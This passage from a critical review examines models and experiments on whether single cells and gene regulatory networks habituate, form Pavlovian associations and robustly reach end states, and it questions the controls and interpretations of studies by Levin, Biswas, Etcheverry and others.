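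Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues (2024), in *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning*, found four mathematical models that show all seven. The work, from the group of Harvard systems biologist Jeremy Gunawardena, starts from two small circuits that are common in cells. In negative feedback, the response produces a memory molecule that suppresses the response. In incoherent feedforward, the stimulus produces the memory molecule directly. Either circuit can habituate and recover, but the group found no settings at which more frequent stimuli made either one habituate faster on its own.

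Connecting two circuits in a row solved the problem. In the main model, the memory in the front circuit decays about 26 times as fast as the one in the back. When stimuli come more often, the fast memory has less time to clear, so the front circuit passes on a weaker signal. The back circuit then builds up less of its slow memory, and its response levels off and recovers sooner. With a pulse every 25 time units, the response took 25 pulses to level off and 2,063 time units to recover. With a pulse every 15 units, it took 14 pulses to level off and 1,549 units to recover. Tripling the strength of those more frequent pulses raised the number needed to level off from 14 to 40.

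An optimisation program had chosen the model's 14 parameters to make it sensitive to frequency and strength, so its success on those two hallmarks shows only that suitable settings exist. The model showed the other hallmarks without further adjustment, which is more impressive. The claim about long-term habituation is the weakest, and Eckert and colleagues acknowledge that long-term habituation and faster relearning both depend on the slow memory not having decayed yet. Long-term memory in animals usually also involves making new proteins, which these models leave out.

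In the commentary *Cellular cognition*, Rajan and Marshall (2024) point out that the main model's components are abstract proteins that nobody has matched to a known pathway. They also list three hallmarks that the model does not show: the decline should be specific to the repeated stimulus, a different stimulus should restore the response, and this restoring effect should itself wear off with repetition. These are the hallmarks that need a second stimulus, and the model has only one input.

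The omission matters because the usual check for fatigue is one of the three. In a model, though, one can inspect directly what has changed. In two of the four models, part of the change is that the receptor, once active, passes through a state in which it cannot respond. Physiologists call this receptor desensitisation and normally try to rule it out before they call a declining response habituation. Eckert and colleagues treat it as one of the model's memories. Either description fits the equations, so anyone who calls these models learners needs to explain why this form of desensitisation counts as learning.

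*Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* uses a model to examine how fading responses could be useful. A simulated receptor feeds a readout, and a store of past activity dampens the response. The readout gains the most information about the signal when the response fades by a moderate amount, and gains less when the dampening is much stronger or weaker. This suggests why evolution might favour such a circuit, even if its parts are no more complicated than those of a receptor that becomes less responsive with use.

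### A latch that passes Pavlov's test

A circuit that stores an association can be simpler still. Let M be the amount of a memory protein that stimulates its own production:

dM/dt = M²/(1 + M²) − 0.4M + (US × CS)

US, the unconditioned stimulus, is 1 while food is present and 0 otherwise. CS, the conditioned stimulus, is 1 while the bell rings and 0 otherwise. When both are 0, M settles at 0 if it starts below 0.5 and at 2 if it starts above 0.5.

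Because the last term is a product, neither food nor the bell adds anything alone. Together they add 1 per unit of time. If they overlap for 0.6 time units, M reaches about 0.59 and then rises to 2 by itself, but if they overlap for 0.4, M reaches about 0.39 and falls back to 0.

In this model, the cell responds whenever food is present, and also whenever the bell is present and M is above 0.5. Before training, the bell alone does nothing. After one long enough pairing with food, it triggers the response, so one self-sustaining protein and a simple rule for reading it are enough to reproduce Pavlov's famous result. In a control where the bell and food come at separate times, M stays at 0 and the bell alone still does nothing.

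Unlike the latch, animals learn how well one event predicts another, not merely that the two occurred together. *Learning Outside the Brain* (Gunawardena, 2022) describes experiments from the late 1960s onwards that showed this. Robert Rescorla made the unconditioned stimulus equally likely with and without the conditioned one. The stimuli still coincided regularly, and the latch would flip at the first long overlap, but the animals did not learn to associate them. Leon Kamin first trained animals on one signal and then presented it together with a new one. A latch for the new signal would flip, but the animals did not learn to respond to it, apparently because it gave them no new information.

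The latch also can't unlearn. If a bell keeps ringing without food, a dog gradually stops salivating to it, which psychologists call extinction. But nothing in the equation brings M down from 2. M has only two resting levels, so it can't store a weak association and later strengthen it, and a hundred pairings leave it at the same level as one pairing.

Timing is another difference. Two short overlaps flip the latch if they come close together, because M has not yet decayed, but they have no lasting effect if they are far apart. Animals tend to show the opposite pattern, needing fewer trials when the time between food deliveries is long compared with the duration of the signal. They also learn when to respond. A rabbit that hears a tone before each puff of air to its eye comes to blink when the puff is due. The latch stores no interval, and the effect on M is the same whether the bell starts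 before or after the food.

Rescorla and Allan Wagner described much of this behaviour with a short equation:

V(new) = V(old) + η(λ − ΣV)

V is how strongly a signal predicts food, λ is the highest V can reach when food comes, η is the learning rate, and ΣV is the sum of V for all the signals present. With η = 0.2 and λ = 1, a new signal's V rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36 and 0.49, so learning is gradual. If a light already has a V of 1, the error is zero and a tone presented with it gains no V, as Kamin found. If food stops coming, λ is 0 and V declines.

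The term in brackets is an error, and V stops changing when the error reaches zero, just as m does in the bacterium. In this respect, *E. coli*'s chemotaxis pathway is closer to a conditioned dog than the latch is, even though the pathway forms no associations. The Rescorla–Wagner equation leaves out timing, however, and Gunawardena thinks animals must be building some internal model of when events occur.

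### Designs that do more than latch

The gene circuit in *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* has one half for food and a matching half for the bell. In each half, the stimulus molecule disables a repressor, but the cell makes the output protein only if that half also contains enough of a "weight" molecule. The cell always makes some of the food weight and none of the bell weight. The output protein drives production of the weight molecule in any half whose stimulus is present, so pairing food with the bell builds up the bell weight too.

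In the simulation, each stimulus lasted 20 minutes. A single pairing was enough to store the association, and the bell alone still produced a response more than eight hours later. The memory lasted about 10.5 hours. By then, a real bacterium would have divided and might have passed the association on to its offspring.

The designers also report extinction, but in their equations the memory fades because the bell weight slowly decays. If the bell rings without food while enough of the weight is left to trigger a response, the cell makes more of the weight. This strengthens the association, whereas ringing the bell alone would weaken it in a dog.

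The model in *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* behaves more like an animal because it uses noise. Its memory protein also has a high and a low state. Food and bell together favour the high state, food alone favours the low one, and without food the protein tends to stay in its current state. Random fluctuations switch the protein between states, and the stimuli change how likely a switch is. In the paper's example, the memory switched on at the third pairing and off at the fourth presentation of food alone.

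Food without the bell weakens this memory, so the circuit has some of the sensitivity to prediction that Rescorla found. The bell without food does nothing, so the circuit still lacks ordinary extinction. Each cell switches abruptly, but if a thousand cells had the same training, the share that responded would grow with each pairing, and someone who measured only the average would see a smooth learning curve.

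Most such designs can link only signals that someone wired in beforehand, whereas a dog can learn about almost any sound. The designers of the 2008 circuit reply that many different stimuli could feed into one input molecule. That answers only part of the objection, because the cell would treat all of them as the same bell. The noisy model does better by spreading each stimulus over many receptors, each with its own memory protein, so that a new combination of receptors can become a bell.

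The number of associations one simulated cell can hold grows with the square root of the number of memory proteins, so quadrupling the proteins doubles the associations. In a population of identical cells, the number grows in direct proportion, even if the cells never communicate.

Learning of this kind may not need a designer. In 2012 Simon McGregor and colleagues used simulated evolution to select chemical networks that could associate two stimuli. The resulting networks varied, and the simplest relied on a single core reaction. In 2022 Stuart Bartlett and David Louapre added memory chemicals to simulated chemical spots that maintain themselves and divide. The spots could then register whether two chemicals in their surroundings tended to occur together.

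These results make it plausible that cells could have evolved associative memory, because it requires so little chemistry. They aren't evidence that cells did evolve it, because in every case a person or a selection program picked the reactions for their ability to learn. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from networks that other researchers had modelled for different reasons.

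## Do models of real gene networks learn?

Public databases hold many mathematical models that biologists built to study cell division, daily rhythms or the immune system. If these models can store associations, real cells may be able to as well.

Levin's group first looked for this ability in *Gene Regulatory Networks Exhibit Several Kinds of Memory* (2021), a survey of 35 Boolean models with at most 25 genes each. *Methods For Modulating The Function Of Biological Regulatory Networks* (Levin and Biswas, 2022), a patent application from Tufts, includes a manuscript of the survey. The 2022 study by Biswas and colleagues instead used 35 differential-equation models, which came from a different database and had ten molecules on average.

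### One training session, step by step

One of the Boolean models describes the network around Aurora kinase A, an enzyme that helps cells divide, in neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Levin and Biswas give an example in which the protein WEE1 plays the part of the food, TPX2 is the bell and PP2A is the dog's salivation. A session runs like this:

1. *Settle.* The program starts with every gene off and runs the model for 500 steps, so that it reaches an attractor.
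2. *Pretest.* It switches WEE1 on and holds it there, and PP2A comes on. It does the same with TPX2 alone, and PP2A does not respond.
3. *Pair.* It holds WEE1 and TPX2 on together, and PP2A comes on.
4. *Relax.* It releases both and lets the model run freely.
5. *Test.* It switches on TPX2 alone, and this time PP2A comes on.

TPX2 gets the same treatment in the pretest and the final test, so the different result must come from what happened in between. But the session includes only one pairing, whereas Pavlov's dogs had many, so it can't show whether the response grows with more pairings.

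In a Boolean model, a response is a flip from off to on or from on to off. In a model with continuous levels, researchers have to decide how large a change counts as a response. Biswas and colleagues recorded the highest and lowest level that each molecule reached while the model ran undisturbed. To stimulate a molecule, they held it at 100 times its highest level or at a hundredth of its lowest. They counted a response if the target's average level during the stimulus was at least double, or at most half, its average during the preceding rest period.

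Both studies looked for five kinds of memory, which are easiest to describe in terms of the dog:

| Kind of memory | Training | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus memory | Food alone | Salivation continues after the food is gone |
| Pairing memory | Food and bell together | Salivation continues after both are gone |
| Transfer memory | Food alone | The bell alone now causes salivation |
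| Associative memory | Food and bell together | The bell alone now causes salivation |
| Consolidation memory | Food and bell together | The bell alone fails at first but works after a rest |

### What the surveys found

In the Boolean survey, 32 of the 35 networks had some kind of memory. Stimulus memory was the most common, followed by transfer memory. Associative memory appeared in only five networks.

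Levin and Biswas divide associative memory into "long recall", in which the association is permanent, and "short recall", in which it is temporary. But their test measures whether the response continues after the stimulus stops, not how long the association lasts. By that test, Pavlov's dog would have long recall if it salivated forever after one ring of the bell, and short recall if it stopped salivating when the bell stopped.

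Biswas and colleagues found some kind of memory in 31 of their 35 models, and three of the four exceptions had fewer than four molecules. The results did not depend on one exact dose. When the researchers used doses of 10 or 50 times a molecule's highest level instead of 100 times, 52% of the models kept the same number of memories and 10% lost some. The memories often lasted when the researchers waited 10 to 100 times longer before testing, though of the 30 networks with stimulus memory, 12 lost more than half of their memories and eight lost all of them.

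Storing two associations was much harder. When the researchers trained a second association after the first, every network lost both, whereas dogs don't forget the bell when they learn about a light. When they trained both at the same time, about half of the random networks kept both, but only two biological networks did, and only for some assignments of roles. Biswas and colleagues suggest that evolution may have committed the biological networks to particular functions, leaving less room for new memories.

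In the 2022 study, the researchers also tested for habituation by stimulating a molecule six times, each time for longer. They required the response to fall by a factor of at least 1.5 from each stimulation to the next, so the sixth response had to be at most 13% of the first. They could run this test on 27 models, and each had at least one pair of molecules that passed. In 17 of the 27, stimulating another molecule stopped the decline for at least one pair. Sensitization also appeared in 27 models, but the researchers found a way to stop it in only eight.

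The habituation result is weaker than it sounds. In the example Biswas and colleagues illustrate, the stimulated molecule never returned to its original level between stimulations. They explain that the next stimulation was therefore weaker, which reduced the response. Habituation means a weaker response to the same stimulus, so this example doesn't qualify.

In July 2025, Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Levin reported in *Communications Biology* that conditioning 29 biological network models tended to raise their causal emergence. Causal emergence measures how far the whole network captures behaviour that its parts do not capture separately.

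### Where the memory sits

As in the circuit of genes A and B, training changes only the levels of the molecules, not the equations, so any record of the past has to be in those levels.

In the neuroblastoma model, pairing leaves some of the other genes in a different state after the program releases WEE1 and TPX2. Those genes determine whether a signal from TPX2 reaches PP2A, so pairing changes where the signal goes without adding any connections to the network.

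This suggests a deflationary reading, in which the surveys found only hysteresis. A system has hysteresis if its present state depends on its past inputs as well as its current ones, and any network with several attractors can behave this way. Biologists had been calling this "memory" for years without meaning anything cognitive by it. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* explains cellular memory as a signal switching a circuit to another steady state, where the circuit stays after the signal ends. Levin and Biswas describe associative learning in a small circuit in much the same way. Food pushes the variable associated with the bell over a threshold, after which the bell alone produces a high response.

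Biswas and colleagues accept that hysteresis may explain the simpler memories, but they think feedback loops may be only one of many ways to store a memory. They are right that a network does not need two resting states. An oscillating network can store information in its timing, because a brief stimulus can permanently shift its rhythm, but this is still an ordinary property of dynamical systems.

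The group has also developed a way to describe network behaviour that hardly needs the word "learning". In *Harnessing the analog computing power of regulatory networks*, Pietak and Levin (2024) present the Regulatory Network Machine, a method for mapping which inputs move a network model to which outcome. They apply it to models of how yeast copes with changes in salt or sugar concentration, how embryonic stem cells specialise, and how signals pass through the PI3K/AKT/mTOR pathways, which help control cell growth.

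A map for the circuit in which genes A and B shut each other off would show that the order of the inputs matters, because after one pulse of extra A and one of extra B, the gene pulsed last stays high. Anyone with this map can choose the right sequence of inputs without thinking of the circuit as a learner. The idea of training adds something only if it helps in cases where nobody has a map.

The deflationary reading can also explain how memories are erased. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* presents an automated search for stimuli that selectively remove a trained response from a simulated network. If training pushes a network from one basin of attraction into another, a different push may well return it. Extinction in animals differs in that it seems to leave the original association intact, since a dog that has stopped salivating to the bell often starts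 again after a rest. However, the preprint reports that the gain in causal emergence remains after the memory is erased. Because the equations are fixed, this would mean that the network did not return to exactly its old state.

### Memory or leftover protein?

A model can pass the test for stimulus memory with a mechanism even simpler than a latch. Suppose a protein changes back and forth between two forms, X and Y, at equal rates, and nothing in the model makes or destroys it. If there is 1 unit in total, each form settles at 0.5. If we hold X at 50, 100 times its normal level, until Y has also risen to 50, both stay at 50 after we stop holding X there.

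Y is now at 100 times its old level and will stay there, so it passes the twofold test. But this model has no feedback loop and has only one resting state for any given amount of protein. The response lasts because the experimenter added protein that the model has no way to remove.

This may matter for one of the examples in the 2022 study, MAPK, a signalling enzyme that can carry zero, one or two phosphate groups. When Biswas and colleagues raised the level of the form with two phosphates, the form with one phosphate kept rising after the stimulus ended. They suggest a possible explanation is feedback in the cycle that adds and removes the phosphates. But models of this cycle often leave out the production and breakdown of the enzyme. If this one does, the enzyme added by the stimulus would remain, which could explain some or all of the rise. A stimulus that speeds up a reaction without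 adding material could test this. The Boolean survey doesn't have this problem, since its genes are only on or off.

### Does the mechanism matter?

Supporters of the programme can reply that learning is defined by behaviour, so explaining how a network produces that behaviour doesn't show that it isn't learning, just as neuroscientists wouldn't show that dogs don't learn by explaining how they do it.

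Whether learning changes a system's "wiring" or its "state" depends partly on how someone chooses to write the model. Equations for a dog's brain would have to treat its synapse strengths as variables, because they change with experience. Those equations could then stay the same throughout training, just as they do in the gene network models. This is a good reply to the objection that "only the state has changed" in those models.

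If mechanism doesn't matter, the case for learning rests entirely on behaviour. By the broad definition that Biswas and colleagues use, most of these models have a memory, but so does a bath, because its water level depends on how long the tap has been running. Conditioning requires more, and one pairing followed by one test can't show extinction, or whether the network responds to how well one stimulus predicts another. The surveys therefore support the claim that many network models can store the effect of a stimulus and a few can store the effect of a combination, but they don't show that the models learn which stimuli predict others.

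### Checking the controls

The Boolean survey counted a memory as associative only if food alone had not already made the bell effective. Psychologists call this effect of food alone pseudoconditioning, and they try to rule it out in animals too. The control mattered because transfer memory, in which food alone is enough, was more common than associative memory. The 2022 study's definition of associative memory does not mention this exclusion, so some of its associations might not have needed the pairing of bell and food.

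Neither study describes a test in which the network gets both stimuli at separate times. The latch in the previous section passes that test, and running the test on the surveyed models would need only a few more simulations for each assignment of roles.

When Biswas and colleagues added random noise to their models, 83% of the models kept their memories and, surprisingly, the average amount of memory rose by 20%, most clearly for associative memory. They take this as a sign that noise helps networks to learn, as it helps some other biological systems to detect signals. But noise can also push a network into a new basin without any training. If that happened between the pretest and the final test, the bell might start to trigger the response by chance, and the program would record an association. A control using untrained networks with the same noise would show how often this happens.

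The researchers compared each biological Boolean network with 100 shuffled versions that kept the number of genes and the number of inputs to each gene, but randomised which genes were connected and what logic they followed. The biological networks had more memory overall, but they stood out mainly for stimulus and transfer memory, and less often for associative memory. The researchers made 280 comparisons, one for each of eight memory categories in each network, and treated a result as significant if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. About 14 comparisons would pass that threshold even if the biological networks were no different from the shuffled ones.

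For the 2022 study, Biswas and colleagues built 500 random networks similar to the biological ones in size and pattern of connections. Most kinds of memory were again more common in the biological networks, where they also survived better when the researchers added or deleted connections. The researchers suggest that natural selection may be responsible. But all the random models used one standard equation for gene activity, whereas the biological models also included proteins and metabolites that follow other kinds of equations. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of evolution from those of different chemistry. Shuffling the connections within each biological model, while keeping its types of reaction, would give a closer match.

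The two surveys' results also differ on which organisms have the most memory. In the Boolean survey, vertebrate networks had much more than invertebrate ones, and the researchers suggested that complex development might favour memory. In 2022 they found memory spread evenly from bacteria to mammals. With only 35 models in each survey, a pattern like this can easily depend on which networks biologists happened to model.

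A network of 25 genes has 13,800 ways to assign the roles of food, bell and salivation, and it counts as having associative memory if just one of them works. This doesn't make the comparison with random networks unfair, because they went through the same kind of search. But an association between two molecules is useful to a cell only if something in the cell's normal life stimulates both together, and neither survey checked whether that happens.

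Biswas and colleagues report a memory capacity of 50% for the MAPK model, but that figure is based on only two cases. Of the six possible assignments, two passed the pretest, and one of those showed memory.

### From models to cells

All of these results depend on the assumptions of the original models. In the Boolean survey, every network started with all its genes off, which may not resemble any real cell, and a different starting state could lead to a different attractor with different memories. All the genes also updated at the same moment. This can produce cycles that would disappear if one gene changed slightly before the other, as in the example of genes A and B alternating forever.

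Models with continuous levels may be wrong about what happens when a molecule is at 100 times its highest level, because biologists usually fit the equations to measurements made under fairly normal conditions. Biswas and colleagues also set the absolute error tolerance of their equation solver at 0.001, so a twofold change in a molecule whose normal level is far below that might be a numerical error. Smaller doses and a stricter tolerance would show which memories are robust.

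Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they studied each network in isolation and that it might behave differently inside a living organism. Nikolay Kukushkin, a neuroscientist who studies memory in cells outside the brain, has similarly said of this kind of work that a simulation shows what is possible, not how cells actually work. Even the best simulated association therefore still needs to be tested in cells, where it might not appear.

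### Training the body to respond to drugs

The group's main practical hope is to use such memories in medicine. If a powerful drug has serious side effects, doctors might give it together with a harmless one until the harmless drug produces the benefit alone. Levin and Biswas seek to patent this method for diseases including cancer and diabetes. One of their patent claims names the five gene networks in which the Boolean survey found associative memory.

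In the simulations, though, a "neutral" stimulus is only one that doesn't affect the chosen response, and it may have many other effects. TPX2 is neutral with respect to PP2A in the neuroblastoma model, but in real cells it helps bring Aurora kinase A to the structure that separates the chromosomes. A drug that activated TPX2 might therefore harm a child with cancer.

Stimulus memory might be more useful than conditioning, because it needs only one drug and was the most common kind of memory in the Boolean survey. If a short course could move a patient's cells into a healthier stable state, the patient could stop taking the drug, and its side effects might matter less. Pietak and Levin's maps are meant to help with this sort of problem by identifying the interventions that give the most control for the least effort.

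These uses are still proposals. Levin and Biswas's evidence for trainable gene networks comes from computer models, and they describe tests on neuroblastoma and immune cells as future work.

They also suggest that some drugs stop working because the patient's cells have habituated to them. In cancer, the usual explanation is that the drug kills the sensitive cells and the resistant ones multiply. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. If the resistance is stored in the state of a network, the right stimulus should make the same cells sensitive again. If the drug has selected for cells with a resistance mutation, the stimulus won't remove the mutation, and the cells should stay resistant unless the stimulus happens to counteract its effect.

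## Do gene networks reach the same end state when they are disturbed?

Navigation is the ability to reach the same place despite interference. It differs from what conditioning experiments test, which is whether past stimuli change a network's response. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, propose that competent navigation is what cognition has in common across very different bodies. The space can be physical, as when a dog crosses a field, but a cell also moves through the possible combinations of gene activity, and an embryo moves through the possible shapes of a body. Hiott's *Navigability* similarly suggests that whether an embodied act is cognitive depends partly on whether someone can model it as a trajectory towards a goal.

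A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl also follows a trajectory through a space, so it matters what "competent" means. Mayalen Etcheverry, Clément Moulin-Frier, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Levin tried to measure the competence of gene networks in *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks*. All their results come from simulations of 30 differential-equation models from a public database, including models of protein signalling and metabolism.

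### Drawing the map

One of the models describes how a protein called RKIP affects ERK, a signalling protein that helps control cell growth. The model has ten molecules, so its state is a point in a ten-dimensional space. To simplify this, the researchers plotted the levels of two molecules at a time on a plane. As the model runs, the point traces a path and eventually stops at what they call a goal state.

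Each pair of molecules counts as a separate "system", so the 30 models yielded 432 systems. The effective sample is smaller than 432 because all pairs from one model share the same equations.

Etcheverry and colleagues define a goal as a steady state that the system "expends effort to reach despite interventions or barriers", and they say that this does not imply purpose. They measured versatility, the ability to reach many different end states from different starting conditions, and robustness, the ability to reach the same end state despite disturbances.

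### A search that sets its own targets

To find the end states, the researchers borrowed a method from robotics called curiosity-driven search. It begins with some random starting levels for all the molecules, runs the model from each, and records where it stops. Then it repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random target on the plane, in an area somewhat larger than the one that the end points found so far cover.
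2. Find the recorded end point closest to the target, and look up the starting levels that led to it.
3. Change those levels slightly at random.
4. Run the model from the new levels and record where it stops.

The targets in this procedure belong to the search program. The network has no access to them and simply follows its equations.

Curiosity search helps when many different starting states lead to the same few end states. If 95% of starting states lead to one corner of the plane, about 95% of random search's runs will end there. Curiosity search picks its targets evenly across the plane, so it keeps returning to the rare starting states that led elsewhere. On average, it had found a wider range of end states after 290 runs than random search found in 900. In the RKIP–ERK model, its end points fell into four clusters, compared with two for random search. For some other systems, random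 search did just as well.

A reviewer for the journal eLife objected that beating random search doesn't show that the method finds a network's true end states. Etcheverry and colleagues replied that nobody knows the true end states of the more complex networks, but they added tests on two simple models whose end states are known. The method found the single steady state of a small metabolic pathway. It also found both steady states of a diabetes model, a healthy one and one with no insulin-producing cells and six times as much glucose. These tests are a useful check for errors, but the researchers say that random search usually succeeds on models this simple. How much the method misses in a complex network remains unknown.

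### Why are there so many end states?

The researchers measured versatility by drawing a small circle around each end point and calculating how much of the plane the circles covered. Systems from human models covered 24% on average. Each circle's radius was about 5% of the plane's width, so covering 24% takes at least 30 different end points, compared with only two in the circuit where genes A and B shut each other off.

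The extra end states probably come from leftover protein, as in the previous section's example. There, a protein switched between forms X and Y but nothing made or destroyed it, so each total amount had its own end state. A search that varies the starting amounts can find a new end state on every run, but only because each run starts with a different total amount of protein.

The researchers' reply to the reviewer suggests that something like this happened in at least one model. The metabolic pathway with a single steady state has a whole spectrum of them in the main study. Its original designers held the levels of some molecules constant, whereas Etcheverry and colleagues let them vary. They did the same in eight other models because they considered it more realistic. A pathway with a constant supply can settle into one steady flow, but if the supply can run down, the end state may depend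 on how much there was at the start. Checking the equations of all 30 models for conserved totals would show how much of the versatility comes from them.

Selection also raised the scores. The researchers excluded any system with fewer than four attractors, so it isn't surprising that the remaining ones had many. They generated 300 random networks for comparison, but none met this requirement, so they used the most versatile ones anyway. Four end points can cover only about 3% of the plane, so the biological networks were almost certain to score higher. Etcheverry and colleagues attribute the random networks' low scores to the type of equation used to model them. In that equation every gene product decays, so totals can't be conserved.

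Versatility also differed between kinds of organism, from 12% for plants to 24% for humans, with bacteria at 14%. The researchers wondered whether versatile molecular networks help make whole organisms versatile. A second reviewer pointed out that the plant category contained only one model, and the researchers agreed that this part was speculative.

### Noise, pushes and walls

For the robustness tests, the researchers chose 45 varied paths from each system and reran each one from the same start with a disturbance. They used three types:

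- *Noise* changed the molecules' levels at random every 1, 5 or 10 seconds.
- *Pushes* suddenly moved the point by 5% to 15% of the extent of its original path, between one and three times.
- *Walls* were one to three barriers across the original path, each 5% to 15% as long as the path's extent. A wall slowed or reversed movement towards it but did not affect movement along it.

The researchers varied the strength and frequency of these disturbances to make 18 versions, and tried each version three times on every path. That makes 2,430 disturbed runs per system and about a million altogether. They scored each run by how far its end point had moved, as a fraction of the original path's extent. A score of 0 means the network reached exactly the same end state.

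Etcheverry and colleagues describe the median shift as "relatively low" for all three types of disturbance, but the systems varied widely. One system reached nearly the same end state whatever walls were in its way, and another did so after almost any combination of pushes. In a third, walls usually blocked the path or diverted it to a different end state.

A pair of molecules from the RKIP–ERK model was the main example of poor resistance to pushes. After a push, the point representing their levels usually followed a path parallel to the old one and stopped somewhere else. Conserved totals would produce this pattern. For example, if X and Y have both settled at 0.5 and a push adds 0.1 to X, both will settle at 0.55. The push test is therefore a good way to tell such an end state from a true attractor, which would bring the point back.

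eLife's final assessment called the study important and the evidence for the method solid. An earlier one had said that the evidence for some parts was incomplete, and the second reviewer still thought so of the proposed applications, which the researchers themselves call preliminary. In one application, they labelled some end states of the RKIP–ERK model "healthy" and others "disease". They then looked for a way to move the network from disease to health by holding one molecule at a series of ten levels, for ten seconds each. The series they found worked from all six disease states they tried, even with added disturbances.

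The reviewer asked whether this required the catalogue of end states, since other methods can also find such interventions. Etcheverry and colleagues answered that they had used the catalogue to locate the disease states and so choose their starting points. That defence seems fair, but in this experiment the steering came from the schedule of levels, which a random search had found, rather than from the network.

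### What an attractor can do without a goal

By the study's definition, the diabetic state is as much a goal of the diabetes model as the healthy one. In the RKIP–ERK model, one of the most robust regions has low RKIP and high ERK, a combination that may be associated with tumours. This is consistent with the cybernetic idea of a goal, which doesn't have to be good for anyone. But the definition also includes effort, which none of the tests measured. They measured only whether the system returned to the same state after a disturbance, and any system at a stable attractor does this if the disturbance is small enough.

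A simple example shows how far this goes. Let x and y be the levels of two molecules, measured from a baseline so that they can be negative:

dx/dt = x − x³

dy/dt = −y

One can picture this as a landscape with two wells, at x = 1 and x = −1, and a ridge between them at x = 0. In both wells, y settles at 0. A point that starts at x = 0.2 and y = 1 moves to the well at x = 1.

The value of x rises by 0.8 along the way. Even at the start, a push back of 15% of that distance, or 0.12, lowers x only to 0.08. The point stays on the same side of the ridge, so it ends in exactly the same place. A push of 0.3 at the start would send it over the ridge into the other well, and nothing in the equations would bring it back.

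If a wall at x = 0.6 stops x from rising but leaves y free to change, the point hits the wall when y is about 0.27. If the wall runs from y = 0.1 to y = 0.4, y keeps falling until the point passes the wall's lower end and continues to the well. The point reaches the same end by a new route, but only passively, as water flows around a rock.

If the wall extends down to y = −0.2, the point slides to y = 0 and stays there, 0.4 from the bottom of the well. To get around the wall, it would have to move to y = −0.2, about 0.45 from the bottom, but these equations always move y towards 0.

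Levin illustrates the same difficulty with a dog that can see what it wants through a fence but has to move away from its goal to get around the fence. Fields and Levin suggest that a system's IQ could be formally defined as its ability to cross a space without getting stuck in this way, and by that definition only the longer wall tests intelligence.

### Could a network find a way around?

Only one more variable is needed to pass the longer wall. Add a molecule z that builds up while x is below 1 and pushes y down:

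dz/dt = (1 − x) − z

dy/dt = −y − z

If z starts at 0, the point still hits the wall. But while x is stuck at 0.6, z approaches 0.4 and drives y away from its final value of 0, towards −0.4. Once the point passes the wall's lower end at y = −0.2, x starts rising again. As x approaches 1, z fades, y returns to 0, and the point settles at the bottom of the well.

This is more than attraction within the plane, because z responds when x has not arrived. The detour is still very limited, though. The circuit always goes down, so if the wall ran from −0.5 to 0.1, the point would get stuck near −0.4, even though the upper end would be much closer. A convincing test would use walls with openings in different places, as Chis-Ciure and Levin's demand for unforeseen obstacles implies.

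In a real network model, the molecules that the researchers didn't plot could include something like z. Some of the million disturbed runs may therefore include real detours, but the published results don't distinguish walls that a point could slide past from walls that would trap it. Researchers could test for real detours by making the walls long enough to trap the point when the unplotted molecules are kept on their undisturbed course. If the network got around such walls only when those molecules were free to respond, its response would explain the detour.

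The study's most impressive examples don't fill this gap. Some of the robust paths contain loops and apparent detours, but these were there before the disturbance. A path through ten dimensions can easily appear to loop when plotted in only two. In the best example with walls, Etcheverry and colleagues report that the network "consistently returns to its original path", whereas James's Romeo finds a different one. In their glossary, they define an organism as goal-directed when it finds "new ways or actions to achieve a similar outcome", and then treat a robust attractor as the equivalent. The data support the claim that many of these models have robust attractors, which is useful to know when choosing a drug target, but they do not yet show that the models find new ways to reach them.

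Flatworms exposed to barium are a better candidate. Barium blocks the potassium channels in their cell membranes and makes their heads explode. Levin describes how the worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium, after changing the activity of only a few genes. They end up with a working head through an unusual pattern of gene activity, and Levin thinks their ancestors never encountered this problem. The main rival explanation is that barium triggers a general response to disrupted ion levels that had already evolved for other reasons. Exposing worms to more familiar ion disturbances and comparing which genes change their activity would help decide between the two explanations.

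## Have living cells and built circuits been shown to learn?

In a simulation, researchers can stimulate any molecule and read the level of every other one. This is harder in living cells. When researchers build a gene circuit, they know where its memory is, but they learn little from it about what natural networks do. A pond creature that learns to ignore taps has a natural memory, but researchers rarely know which molecules hold it.

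### A Pavlovian circuit in *E. coli*

In 2014 Haoqian Zhang and colleagues built a conditioning circuit from four genetic modules in living *E. coli*. The bacteria responded to one of two signals only after they had received both together. Each cell's change was all-or-nothing, but the population's response rose gradually with training, much as in the noisy model with a thousand simulated cells.

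So genes can store an association in a real cell, where molecules are scarce, their numbers fluctuate, and growth keeps diluting them. But this is weak evidence about the networks *E. coli* already has. Like most of the theoretical designs, the circuit could link only the two signals its designers built it to link.

Because large circuits are hard to fit into one cell, Javier Macía, Blai Vidiella and Ricard Solé proposed three designs in 2017 that divide the work between two strains of microbe. In some of the designs, associations fade over time. They did not train any cultures. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) adds minimal gene circuits for habituation, sensitization and the benefit of spreading training over time.

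*E. coli* also has a natural response that looks like an association but need not be learned. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (2021) describes how the bacterium's genes respond in almost the same way to a drop in oxygen as to a rise in temperature, probably because the two occur together inside a mammal's gut. Natural selection can build this link into the genes over many generations, and a cell would still show it even if its recent ancestors had never been near a gut. To demonstrate learning, an experimenter has to change the response by changing what the cell experiences.

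### Spaced pulses in human cells

Students remember more when they spread their study over several sessions than when they cram, and many animals show the same pattern. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells* (2024), Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues tested for this pattern in two lines of human cells grown in dishes, one of them from kidney. They engineered the cells to make luciferase, an enzyme that produces light, when a protein called CREB was active. CREB switches on genes, and neurons use it to form long-term memories. The researchers trained the cells with pulses of chemicals that activate the pathways leading to CREB. Four spaced pulses produced more luciferase, for longer, than a single massed pulse.

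Spaced pulses also activated CREB and the signalling protein ERK more strongly and for longer. Blocking either protein removed the advantage of spacing. This is unusually good evidence about the mechanism in naturally occurring pathways.

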